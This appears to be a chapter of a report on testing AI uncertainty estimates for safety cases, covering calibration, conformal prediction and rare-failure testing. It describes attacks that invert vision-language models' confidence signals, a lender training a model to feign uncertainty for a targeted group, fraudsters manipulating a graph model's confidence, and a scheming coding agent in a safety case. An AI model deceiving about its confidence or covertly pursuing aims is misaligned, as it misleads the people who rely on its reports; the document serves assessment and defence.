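In the strictest test of this kind, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (August 2026), Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues attacked four models that answer questions about pictures, using three sets of questions. For each of the twelve combinations of model and question set, they took 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones. By altering the pictures, their software pushed the model's confidence down on right answers and up on wrong ones. It could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people can occasionally notice if they look closely, and the model's answer had to stay identical to the last character.

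They attacked seven signals, including token probabilities and several probes, and measured the discrimination of each. On the original pictures, the median across the seven signals was between 72% and 83%, depending on the combination. Under attack, it was 9% or less in all twelve combinations. Chance would give 50%, so the attacked signals had become good indicators of the opposite of what they should show. Of the 84 individual results under attack, 83 were below chance and the other was 52%.

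The attacker in this test knew which answers were right, which a real attacker usually wouldn't, so the figures are an upper limit on the damage. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried an attacker who assumes that the model's high-confidence answers are right and its low-confidence ones wrong. Discrimination fell to between 26% and 46% for the only two signals on which they could test this fairly.

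To see how the attack would affect a working system, they set a threshold that accepted 10% of the wrong answers on the original pictures. In the worst combination, the attack got 85% of the previously rejected wrong answers accepted. They then adjusted the results for how often each model is normally wrong. In all twelve combinations, attacking the signal behind the threshold made the accepted answers less accurate than if the system had accepted everything. An attack designed for a different signal had this effect in eight of the twelve.

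Training a probe to resist the attack made it less informative. In one combination, a probe lightly trained in this way had 86.5% discrimination on the original pictures and 6.1% under attack. Heavier training raised discrimination under attack to 38.5%, still below chance, and lowered it to 62.9% on the original pictures. The attack was less successful when answers were long, and the probes on two of the four models stayed above chance. Khanmohammadi and colleagues could not explain why. Their main tests didn't include agreement between samples, which may be harder or easier to attack.

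### Using a separate model as the checker

If a model's own signals are so easy to manipulate, a developer might have another model do the checking. Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave the picture, the question and the answer to an independently trained model and asked it whether the answer was right. The attacker had full access to the answering model throughout. The results are averages over twelve pairs of models:

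| Attacker's access to the checking model | Discrimination of the checking model |
|---|---|
| No attack on either model | 65.5% |
| None | 57.1% |
| Can see whether it accepts an answer | 60.1% |
| Can see its exact scores | 48.0% |
| Full access to its internals | 28.7% |

An attacker with no access to the checking model did much less damage to its signal than to the answering model's own signal, which had about 5% discrimination on the same pictures. But the checking model's 57% is only a little better than a coin toss, and these checking models weren't very good even without an attack. A developer who wants to use one should first measure how well it works on normal inputs. They should then keep its scores secret, because the large losses came only once the attacker could see the scores or the internals.

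### Owners who create false uncertainty

The attacker can also be the company that owns the model. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants but would get into trouble for rejecting them. The lender trains its model to give low-confidence predictions for these applicants, so the system labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a slow and demanding review, where many give up. Regulators see few rejections and a system that appears cautious.

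To show that a model can be made underconfident about a chosen group, Rabanser and colleagues trained one to predict whether borrowers would repay. They targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the data. The training pushed the model towards 60% confidence in the right answer for this group. The model was still right about 94% of them, and its overall accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 91.7% before. The error rate doesn't reveal the manipulation, but calibration does, because 60% confidence is far below 94% accuracy.

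An auditor could check this easily with full access to the model, but companies are reluctant to give it. If the company runs the check itself, it can make up the confidence figures. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. It works as follows:

1. The company commits to a particular model, which it can't swap for another during the audit, and the auditor supplies test cases with known answers.
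2. The company runs the model on the cases and proves that the results really came from that model.
3. The protocol groups the results by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers.
4. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below a published limit.

For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of data per test case, so 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes. A larger model that estimates people's ages from photographs needed 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per case, so 1,000 cases would take nearly four days and more than a terabyte on the benchmark laptop. Today's largest models would require far more time and data.

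The test cases must also include enough people from the targeted group. An auditor who doesn't suspect discrimination against young people who want to renovate their homes may have hardly any of them in the sample. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed such cases. A failed check doesn't prove dishonesty, because models are often poorly calibrated by accident. The proof covers only the model the company committed to, so the auditor needs further proof that the company uses the same model for its real decisions.

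### Errors that never change

Confidence can also be misleading when nobody interferes with it. The most common method based on agreement is semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

entropy = −(p1 × ln p1 + p2 × ln p2 + …)

Here p1, p2 and so on are the shares of the answers in each group. If a model answers "Canberra" six times out of ten and "Sydney" four times, the entropy is 0.67, which indicates doubt. If it gives the same answer all ten times, the entropy is 0, which indicates the highest possible confidence, whether that answer is "Canberra" or "Sydney".

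The hospital could easily have this problem, because some heart attacks feel like indigestion. If the sorter has learned to treat indigestion as routine, it may mark a message describing such a heart attack as routine every time, and a method based on agreement would give that answer a high certainty score.

Rewording the question exposes some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when the question is reworded from errors that recur whatever the wording. If an error disappears, the model evidently has the knowledge to answer correctly, and the disagreement between its answers would reveal the problem. If the error recurs, the answers agree, and that agreement can be mistaken for confidence.

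Many developers lower a model's sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to make a product more consistent. But in experiments with Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found even more wrong answers with high certainty at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. The hospital should therefore test the sorter's confidence at the temperature it will use.

Newer models seem to have the same problem. In *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) tested four models that reason at length before they answer, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Rewording the questions or asking the models for their confidence gave little or no improvement over asking the same question repeatedly. The researchers think this is because training with rewards makes the models' answers less varied, which leaves these methods less to measure.

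### Do most methods only cluster outputs?

*Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, May 2026) argues that such failures are unavoidable with the usual methods for language models, because these are all forms of unsupervised clustering, which groups items by similarity without being told which are right. Semantic entropy does this explicitly, while other methods build a network of similar answers and estimate how many separate groups it contains. Both measure how tightly the answers cluster, and they can cluster as tightly around a wrong answer as around a right one.

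They make exceptions for token probabilities, for ensembles and for probes trained on labelled answers. But they say that token probabilities work poorly for free-form text and that ensembles of large models cost too much for most developers, so only the probes remain as a practical exception.

One objection is that uncertainty is supposed to describe what a model believes, so a model that has learned a falsehood should report high confidence in it, and the fault lies in what it learned. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction but reply that a confidence figure is useful for safety only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. They are surely correct where release decisions are concerned, because accurately reporting the sorter's mistaken belief wouldn't get a wrongly marked message to a nurse.

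Critics can also point out that agreement predicts correctness fairly well on standard tests. Chen and colleagues answer that easy cases dominate the average scores on these tests and can hide the confident errors that do the most harm. This is plausible, but how much it matters depends on how often the system makes such errors in actual use.

Their argument is weakest for P(True), which involves only one answer and so has no set of answers to cluster. They say that it implicitly clusters the model's internal states, citing a plot in which answers with high and low P(True) lie in different regions. But almost any score that depends on the internal states should show the same separation, including one from a probe trained on labelled answers.

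In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used questions that invite common misconceptions. They calculated the model's average internal state for right answers and for wrong ones, then scored each new answer by which average it was closer to. This is about as simple as clustering gets, yet its discrimination was within two percentage points of a trained probe's. Methods that used the internal states without labels reached only 51% to 62%. Labels therefore seem to matter much more than whether a method uses clustering.

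Across eleven models, the probes reached 80% to 97% discrimination on the misconception questions, far better than semantic entropy and P(True). On ordinary questions, they did no better than those methods. Chen and colleagues are therefore right about falsehoods that a model has learned thoroughly, as are their critics in saying that agreement can be good enough on other questions.

When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on labelled answers to one set of questions and tested it on another, discrimination was 39% to 66%, close to chance. Training on several sets together raised it to 73% to 91% for all but the smallest models. The hospital therefore couldn't buy a probe trained on general knowledge and expect it to work on patients' messages. Doctors would need to label some of the hospital's own messages, though perhaps not very many. On GPT-2, a small early model, 25 labelled answers gave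 69% discrimination and 100 gave 76%.

Cho and colleagues also tested their probes on prepared answers rather than text the models wrote freely, so performance in a real product may be worse. The signals that Khanmohammadi and colleagues inverted included probes trained on labelled answers, so although labels can help with stable errors, they don't protect against an attacker.

### When an attack should block a release

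Nearly every uncertainty signal fails against an attacker with enough access, so rejecting systems for that alone would rule out almost all use of confidence figures. The assessor has to ask whether anyone who would gain from a false figure has access to the input or the signal, and how much the safety case relies on that figure.

A successful attack on a model's confidence should often block its use in fraud detection. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that classify items, such as accounts, by their links to others. By adding and removing links, they changed the models' confidence without changing the classifications. They suggest that a fraudster could transact with highly trusted accounts to make the model very confident that the fraudster's own account is legitimate. Alternatively, the fraudster could transact with a mixture of accounts to lower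 a fraud score from 99% to 60%, which may be too low for automatic action.

The experiments assumed full knowledge of the model, which a fraudster may not have. But fraudsters create the model's inputs and profit from its mistakes. A bank shouldn't let high confidence replace human review in fraud detection until it has shown that the model's confidence scores stay reliable against attackers with realistic access.

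Patients also write the inputs to the hospital's sorter, but they have little reason to make it label their own emergency as routine with high confidence. Some may exaggerate to get a faster reply, which would take up nurses' time. The attacks on pictures required full access to the answering model and a separate calculation for every picture, and the altered pictures did not work on other models, so these attacks are a poor reason to reject a text sorter that runs on the hospital's own computers. The indigestion problem is a much better reason because it can occur without an attacker.

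The sorter also meets the hospital's limit without relying on its confidence figures. Its miss rate in the test was well below that limit, and handing messages to nurses can only reduce it. If the sorter missed 5% of urgent messages and relied on nurses to catch most of them, a practical attack on its confidence would be enough reason to block the release.

The share of inputs that come from attackers also matters. In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose that only one input in twenty comes from an attacker, so confidence rises on 3 wrong answers instead of 60. The error rate among accepted answers then rises from 1% to 1.4%. A search engine could tolerate that, but a bank could not if each of those 3 answers let through a large theft. Attackers who can choose their inputs will also concentrate on the cases that the model gets wrong.

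Owners are a special case because they control the uncertainty signal. If a lender uses low confidence to justify delaying applications, a regulator shouldn't accept the lender's confidence figures unless an outsider has checked their calibration on the people affected. There is less reason to worry when the owner pays for false uncertainty, as a hospital does when it pays nurses to read more messages.

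When a developer presents a failed attack as evidence that a signal is safe, that evidence is useful only if the attack targeted both the signal and its defence. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, a defence that averages a score over many copies of an image with random noise added. In the combinations they tested, it appeared to work against an attack designed for a different target, but failed when they designed the attack to account for the smoothing.

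## Testing whether a model's uncertainty estimates are accurate

Few people would gain from attacking the hospital's message sorter, so the accuracy of its percentages on ordinary messages matters more than its resistance to attack. To measure that accuracy, the assessor needs held-out cases, which are cases with known answers that nobody used to train the model, adjust its percentages or choose the 90% threshold. A model can look well calibrated on the cases its developers used to adjust it and still be poorly calibrated on new ones.

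A published comparison of methods can't replace this test. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming. The two that did best overall measure how similar a model's sampled answers are, but the results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before it answered. None of the tasks resembled sorting patients' messages.

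### Four measures on the same messages

Suppose doctors label 1,000 new messages as urgent or routine, and the assessor compares their labels with the sorter's. For simplicity, this sorter outputs only three confidence levels. Nearly all of its mistakes are routine messages marked urgent.

| Stated confidence | Messages | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| 90% | 300 | 255 | 85% |
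| 60% | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 885 | 88.5% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and the share right, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = sum of (share of cases in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

For the sorter, this is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.04, or four percentage points. The sorter is overconfident at 99% and 90% and underconfident at 60%. Its average confidence equals the share of marks that are right, 88.5%, so an assessor who compared only the overall averages would have found no error.

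Real models report many different percentages, so the assessor has to group them, for example into ten equal ranges. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the choice of groups can change the result and even which method looks better. Small groups also inflate the measured error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 90% confidence to only ten messages, the share it gets right will differ from 90% by an average of seven percentage points by chance. With 1,000 messages, the average difference is 0.8 points.

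The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right mark and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A correct mark made with 99% confidence contributes 0.0001 and a wrong one contributes 0.98, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The sorter scores 0.093. If it reported its overall accuracy, 88.5%, as its confidence for every message, its ECE would be zero but its Brier score would be worse, at 0.102. Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe.

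The score also shows where a model could improve, because it splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

The calibration error here is the average squared gap, 0.0028. Resolution is the average squared difference between the share right in each group and the overall 88.5%, which is 0.0117. Base uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is 0.885 × 0.115, or 0.1018. Perfect calibration would therefore improve the sorter's score only from 0.093 to 0.090. Better separation of right marks from wrong ones would improve it more.

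The usual measure of this discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which counts ties as half:

AUROC = P(right mark has higher confidence) + ½ × P(tie)

Pairing each of the 885 right marks with each of the 115 wrong ones gives 101,775 pairs. The right mark has higher confidence in 66,750 of them, and the two tie in 24,775. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is 77.8%.

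The assessor can also plot the error rate against the share of messages that the hospital accepts without review. If it accepts only marks at 99% confidence, it accepts half the messages, and 2% of these marks are wrong. If it also accepts those at 90%, it accepts 80% of the messages with an error rate of 6.9%. If it accepts everything, the error rate is 11.5%. (Researchers call this the risk–coverage curve. "Coverage" there means the share of cases accepted, not how often a range or set contains the true answer.)

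### Matching the measure to the decision rule

| How the hospital uses the confidence figures | What the assessor should measure |
|---|---|
| It calculates the expected harm from trusting a mark | ECE close to the threshold, and the Brier score |
| It accepts marks at 90% confidence or more | Error rate and share accepted at 90% |
| Nurses check the 200 least certain messages each day | Error rate among the messages they don't check |
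| It compares two models before it chooses a threshold | AUROC and the whole curve |
| It lets the sorter give both marks when in doubt | Coverage, and how often the sorter gives both |

The hospital accepts the sorter's marks when it reports at least 90%, so the most important figures are the 6.9% error rate and the 80% of messages accepted. Calibration matters less here, because if the sorter reported 45% wherever it now reports 90%, the hospital could lower its threshold to 45%. But anyone who uses the percentage to calculate expected loss needs it to be an accurate probability. AUROC is useful for comparing models, but it averages over thresholds that the hospital would never use.

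All these measures give the same weight to marking an urgent message routine, which is the dangerous mistake, as to marking a routine message urgent. The assessor should therefore repeat the calculations using only the messages the sorter marked routine.

### What averages hide

Suppose the sorter assigns 90% confidence to its answer on each of 1,000 messages, 500 from adults about themselves and 500 from parents about their children. It is right on 99% of the messages about adults and 81% of those about children. Overall it is right on 90%, so its ECE is zero, even though its error rate is 19 times as high for children as for adults.

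Real systems have gaps like this. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. The systems could answer yes or no, or say that the data were insufficient or the case medically ambiguous. They also stated their confidence. On the half of the cases reserved for the final test, the results for all systems together were:

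| Answer | Average stated confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 89.4% | 85.6% | 4 points |
| No | 89.1% | 65.7% | 23 points |
| Not enough data | 83.9% | 54.4% | 30 points |
| Medically ambiguous | 79.7% | 33.6% | 46 points |

The overall gap is about 17 points, but it is much smaller for "yes" verdicts and much larger for the rest. A hospital that subtracted 17 points from every percentage would still trust the "ambiguous" verdicts much too often.

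The remedy is to calculate the error separately for each group that matters and record its direction. Chance differences are larger in smaller groups, so an assessor who searches through enough of them will find one that looks terrible by chance. It is better to choose the groups before seeing the results, starting with those where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that should contain the true one in, say, 90% of cases. It works with any model that scores the possible answers. For the sorter, there are four steps:

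1. Collect labelled messages that nobody used for training, for example 99 of them.
2. For each message, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct mark. This error score is high when the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the 99 error scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cutoff. With n messages and a permitted failure rate of α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
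4. For a new message, include every mark for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.7, the set includes every mark with a probability of at least 30%. When the model gives "urgent" a probability of 80%, the set contains only "urgent". When it gives "urgent" 60%, the set contains both marks, and the hospital sends the message to a nurse.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model. If the new message is interchangeable with the other 99, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct mark. A poor model has to give both marks more often to reach the same coverage as a good one.

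Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. It fails if the hospital collects its labelled messages in summer and uses the sorter during flu season, or if it later opens the service to children. It also fails for an AI agent's successive steps, because each step depends on the earlier ones. Lin and colleagues list guarantees for such sequences as an open problem.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all the sets of labelled messages the hospital might have collected. With 99 messages, the true coverage of the hospital's cutoff could easily be 86% or 94%. With 999, it would usually be within two points of 90%.

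Coverage also doesn't measure the error rate among the messages that no nurse sees. Suppose 400 of 1,000 messages get both marks, so their sets always contain the correct one. At 90% coverage, 100 of the 1,000 sets miss the correct mark. All 100 must be among the 600 messages with a single mark, so about 17% of the single marks are wrong.

Average coverage doesn't guarantee the same coverage in each subgroup. If two thirds of the messages come from adults writing about themselves and have 96% coverage, and the remaining third have 78%, the average is still 90%. Coverage can be even lower for rare cases. If 5% of messages are urgent, a method could leave "urgent" out of the prediction set for all of them and still have 95% coverage.

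The hospital can fix this by choosing a separate cutoff for each group, for instance by using only urgent messages to decide when the set must include "urgent". Each group then has its own guarantee, but for 99% coverage it needs at least 99 labelled cases. With fewer, the method can guarantee this coverage only by including every possible answer. Patients also belong to many overlapping groups, and no hospital can collect enough messages for all of them.

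Researchers rarely test coverage. Ou and colleagues list nearly 100 uncertainty quantification methods for language models, and they include coverage among the evaluations for only nine.

### When the grading is wrong

All these measures require knowing which answers are right. When there are thousands of answers, researchers usually grade them with software, and grading mistakes can make a bad uncertainty method look good.

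Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when this happens. Let a be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and b the share graded wrong that really are wrong. If the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the confidence scores, their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

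When a and b are both 90%, a method with a true AUROC of 80% has a measured AUROC of 74%, and one with a true AUROC of 70% has a measured AUROC of 66%. Both measurements are too low, but the better method still scores higher.

The ranking is no longer reliable if the grader's mistakes are related to the methods' scores. If the grader tends to accept wrong answers when a method is confident, or reject right answers when it is not, the measured AUROC is too high. The opposite pattern makes it too low. Because this error differs between methods, a worse method can rank above a better one. More data won't help, because the error is systematic.

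Santilli and colleagues found that this happens in practice because of answer length. One common confidence score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If each token has a probability of 95%, an answer of 10 tokens scores 60% and one of 30 tokens scores 21%, so longer answers look less certain. A common type of grader counts how many words an answer shares with a reference answer and penalises extra words. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" gets 0.29 out of 1, well below the usual pass mark of 0.5. A long correct answer can therefore get a low confidence score and also be marked wrong, so the method appears to have detected an error.

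One study tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders, on four models and four sets of questions. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods. The study also used answer length as an uncertainty score. Length was competitive with real methods when the grader compared words, but came last when a language model did the grading.

Santilli and colleagues had four people judge each of 450 answers to find out which graders to trust. The language-model graders agreed best with the human judgements, so the researchers recommend using them, but only after checking them against human judgement on each new task. They also warn that if the same model produces both the grades and the confidence scores, its errors in the two may be related.

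Their human check also has limits. All 450 answers came from one small model answering factual questions in a single sentence. The judges were told to compare each answer with the reference and not to use their own knowledge, so they couldn't catch a wrong reference answer.

If the doctors grading the hospital's test see the sorter's percentages first, they may agree with its most confident marks, which would make its AUROC too high. The hospital should hide the percentages from them, have a second doctor label some of the messages independently, and find out what later happened to some of the patients.

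### Allowing for chance

Suppose the doctors' labels are correct and the sorter misses 3 of 300 urgent messages. The estimated miss rate is 1%, half the hospital's limit of 2%, but the hospital still needs to know how high the true rate could be.

The Clopper–Pearson bound answers this without approximation. For each possible true rate p, it uses the chance of seeing three misses or fewer:

P(3 or fewer) = sum, for k from 0 to 3, of C(300, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(300 − k)

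Here C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages out of 300. The chance falls as p rises:

| True miss rate | Chance of 3 or fewer misses in 300 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 65% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 2.6% | 5% |
| 3% | 2% |

The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 2.6%, the rate at which the chance reaches 5%. So this test doesn't show with 95% confidence that the sorter meets the limit, even though the estimated rate is well below the limit. The hospital's original test on 1,000 messages did show this. The method also works when a test finds no errors, which matters for rare failures.

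The calculation requires independent cases. Suppose the 300 results came from running the sorter three times on each of 100 messages, and it missed one message all three times. The estimate is still 1%, but the hospital has seen only one miss in 100 messages, so the upper bound is 4.7%. Several messages from the same patient cause a similar problem.

ECE and AUROC have no such simple formula. The usual solution is to draw 1,000 messages at random from the 1,000 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculate the measure. After doing this a few thousand times, the assessor can report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

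### Freezing the rule before the final test

If the hospital tries many thresholds on its test messages and keeps the one that works best, some of that threshold's success will be luck. To avoid this, Chatrath and colleagues used half of their 750 cases to choose a threshold for each AI system, froze it, and then tested it on the other 375. If a threshold fails, nobody may adjust it and test it again on the same cases.

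They judged the AI system and the human reviewers together:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of the review

For a reliability target of 76%, the frozen threshold for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 sent 29.6% of the cases to a clinician, and 83.7% of the accepted answers were right. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that the clinicians would be right 90% of the time, which gives a combined reliability of 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9, or 85.6%. Replacing the 83.7% with its Clopper–Pearson lower bound reduces the total to 82.6%, which is still above the target, so the arrangement qualified. GLM-5.2 didn't qualify because its lower bound was 72.5%, even though its estimate was 76.2%.

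Chatrath and colleagues repeated this for 31 targets and all 16 systems, which made 496 policies (rules for which answers go to a person). When they chose the threshold that met the target on the first half of the cases while sending the fewest answers to a person, only 46% of the policies met the target on the second half. When they required an extra five percentage points on the first half, 95% of the policies met the target on the second.

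The margin works because a threshold that only just meets a target probably does so partly by luck, and because the lower bound always lies below the estimate. But it also creates more work for people. GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points to qualify at 76%, and the share of cases sent to clinicians would have risen from 10.9% to 32%. The right margin also depends on the number of cases, so five points won't necessarily suit other organisations.

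A model needs less review when its confidence better separates correct answers from wrong ones. Without review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on the first half of the cases, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But Sonnet 5's confidence had an AUROC of 68%, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 needed review for 39.2% of the cases to qualify at the same target.

The weakest part of the study is its assumption that human reviewers are right 90% of the time, because no clinician reviewed the cases. Reviewers get the cases that the AI system found hardest, so they may well do worse than usual. They may also be too ready to agree with the AI's answer. If they are right only 80% of the time, the average share of cases that needs review rises from 53% to 76%. Some policies qualified only by sending every case to a clinician, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's did at the 76% target. These policies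 met the target only because of the assumed reviewer accuracy, and the AI system decided none of the cases.

Chatrath and colleagues report how accurate reviewers must be for each policy to qualify. At the 76% target, Sonnet 5's policy needs reviewers who are right at least 68% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Luna's needs 89%. A hospital could check whether its own clinicians are accurate enough by having them review a sample of the cases the AI system was least sure about. It would also need a much higher target than 76% for anything dangerous, and therefore many more test cases.

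### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent may search, read and act dozens of times before it finishes a task. While it works, its user needs to know how likely the whole task is to succeed. Confidence estimates for the individual steps aren't enough to work this out, because the overall chance also depends on how failures at different steps are related. Confidence in a safety case likewise depends on how failures of its individual claims are related.

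Lin and colleagues propose a protocol for testing an agent's forecasts:

- At every step, the agent states how likely it is to complete the whole task, and the assessor compares this with the final outcome.
- The assessor reports the error separately for early and late steps, including its direction.
- A simple rival forecast uses only the number of steps taken so far. It may not use the total number, which nobody knows during the task.
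- The assessor reports a calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC, because a forecast can do well on one and badly on another.
- To measure chance variation, the assessor resamples whole tasks and refits any adjusted forecast each time, since all the steps in a task share one outcome.

The tests used 300 questions that required searching several articles, and simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. "Step count" in the table is the forecast used for comparison.

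| Model and task | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, step count | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 12.5 points | 4.6 points | 59% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 20.9 points | 2.1 points | 53% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 65.0 points | 0.9 points | 29% | 77% |

On the household tasks, the number of steps predicted success much better than the agents' own estimates of their chances. Successful attempts usually ended early, so a long one was probably failing. Llama's forecasts were misleading because it tended to be more confident when it was about to fail. On the questions, the differences between the two forecasts were too small to rule out chance.

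Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (72% compared with 66%), but its ECE was twice as high, at 24.8 points. However, its stated confidence separated successes from failures better than the step count did. The better forecast therefore depends on the model and the task, so each new use needs its own test.

In all four tests, the agents were overconfident late in a task. On the questions, Qwen's forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. The overall figure of 12.5 points does not show this change of direction. The evidence is weaker for the best current models, because Lin and colleagues tested Gemini only on the short tasks, where it rarely needed many steps.

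A warning also has to come early enough. In attempts at household tasks where the agents made a mistake, the first mistake came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. On average, both agents had stated more than 84% confidence in the mistaken step. They often repaired the damage, but at most one in ten of these attempts still succeeded, because the repairs used up too many of the 50 available steps.

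Developers can improve calibration using a modest number of completed tasks with known outcomes. On the question task, adjusting Qwen's forecasts with 25 labelled runs improved their calibration in about three quarters of the trials, and using 200 runs improved it in almost every trial. More runs did not improve discrimination. In the household tasks, the same kind of adjustment reduced Llama's ECE from 65 points to less than 0.1, but only by giving nearly every attempt the same low chance of success. Its AUROC was then 50%, which is no better than chance.

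## Checking figures for rare and severe failures

A test with a few thousand cases can show whether a model is right nine times out of ten when it reports 90% confidence, but it reveals very little about whether 99.99% confidence is accurate. Suppose the hospital's message sorter reports 99.99% on 1,000 messages. If that figure is accurate, there is a 90% chance that all 1,000 marks are right. If the sorter's true accuracy is 99.9%, it makes ten times as many errors, but its calibration error is less than a tenth of a percentage point and there is still a 37% chance that all 1,000 marks are right.

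That small gap matters when a mistake can kill someone. If marking a message wrongly does 10,000 times as much harm as asking a nurse to read it, the sorter should act alone only above about 99.99% confidence. At 99.9%, acting alone does about ten times as much expected harm as asking the nurse.

### How many trials without a failure

Suppose the hospital wants the sorter to miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the messages that describe a life-threatening emergency. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent messages is (1 − p)^n. The tester needs enough messages to push this chance down to 5%, so that a clean run would be surprising if the rate were p or higher. Solving for n gives

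n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is roughly 3/p. (It is the Clopper–Pearson bound for a test with no errors.) For 1 in 10,000 the exact answer is 29,956 messages. A hospital that receives five such messages a day would need more than 16 years to collect them.

Each failure that turns up makes the test longer:

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
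|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

The tester has to choose a column in advance. If the tester extends a test from 30,000 trials to 47,000 whenever a failure occurs, a system that fails exactly 1 time in 10,000 will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developers fix the fault, they have a new system and the count starts again.

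Good systems can also fail the test. A system that fails on average once in 100,000 trials, a tenth of the claimed rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

### A claim of 1 in 10,000 for a coding agent

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues published a trial safety case for a coding agent at an imaginary robotics company. Its top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code.

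The draft was meant to support a decision about funding more work, not about deployment, and most of its evidence is marked "to be gathered". Barrett and colleagues also list as an open problem that nobody has derived the target or assessed confidence in it.

One trial of this claim is a whole three-month deployment, not one coding task. Demonstrating the claim directly would take 30,000 deployments without unacceptable harm, or 7,500 years if one company ran them one after another. If 30,000 identical companies each ran one, the deployments would take three months, but the tester would then have to wait until the robots wore out.

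Counting single code changes doesn't reduce the amount of experience the tester needs. If the agent makes 10,000 changes in three months, the chance of harm per change has to be below about 1 in 100 million, and the tester needs 300 million harmless changes.

Dividing the claim makes direct testing even harder. The safety case allots half of the permitted risk to human malice, a quarter to the agent's mistakes and a quarter to scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues an aim the company doesn't share. Each quarter is a risk of 1 in 40,000, so testing it directly would take about 120,000 deployments.

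The company therefore has to rely on barriers such as code checks and physical limits on the robots. Suppose two barriers each let through 1 in 100 harmful changes. If they fail independently, both will miss a given harmful change only 1 time in 10,000, and 300 trials without a miss would be enough to support the 1 in 100 figure for each barrier. But the tester also needs evidence that the barriers fail independently. To show that the second barrier misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the changes that got past the first, the tester needs about 300 such changes. If the first barrier misses 1 in 100, finding them takes about 30,000 harmful changes, as many as it would take to test the 1 in 10,000 figure directly.

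Software testers can at least plant harmful changes. The trial safety case calls for this, and for measuring whether different checking tools miss the same ones. Planting 30,000 changes may be practical, but the result applies only to similar changes, and a scheming agent might write different ones. The case also requires new validation whenever the company changes the model, its supporting software or its permissions.

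### The classic limits

Two papers from 1993 applied this arithmetic to aircraft, where the usual target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no practical test could confirm such a rate. By the formula above, it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. They also rejected multiplying the failure rates of several separately written programs run together, because those programs can fail on the same inputs.

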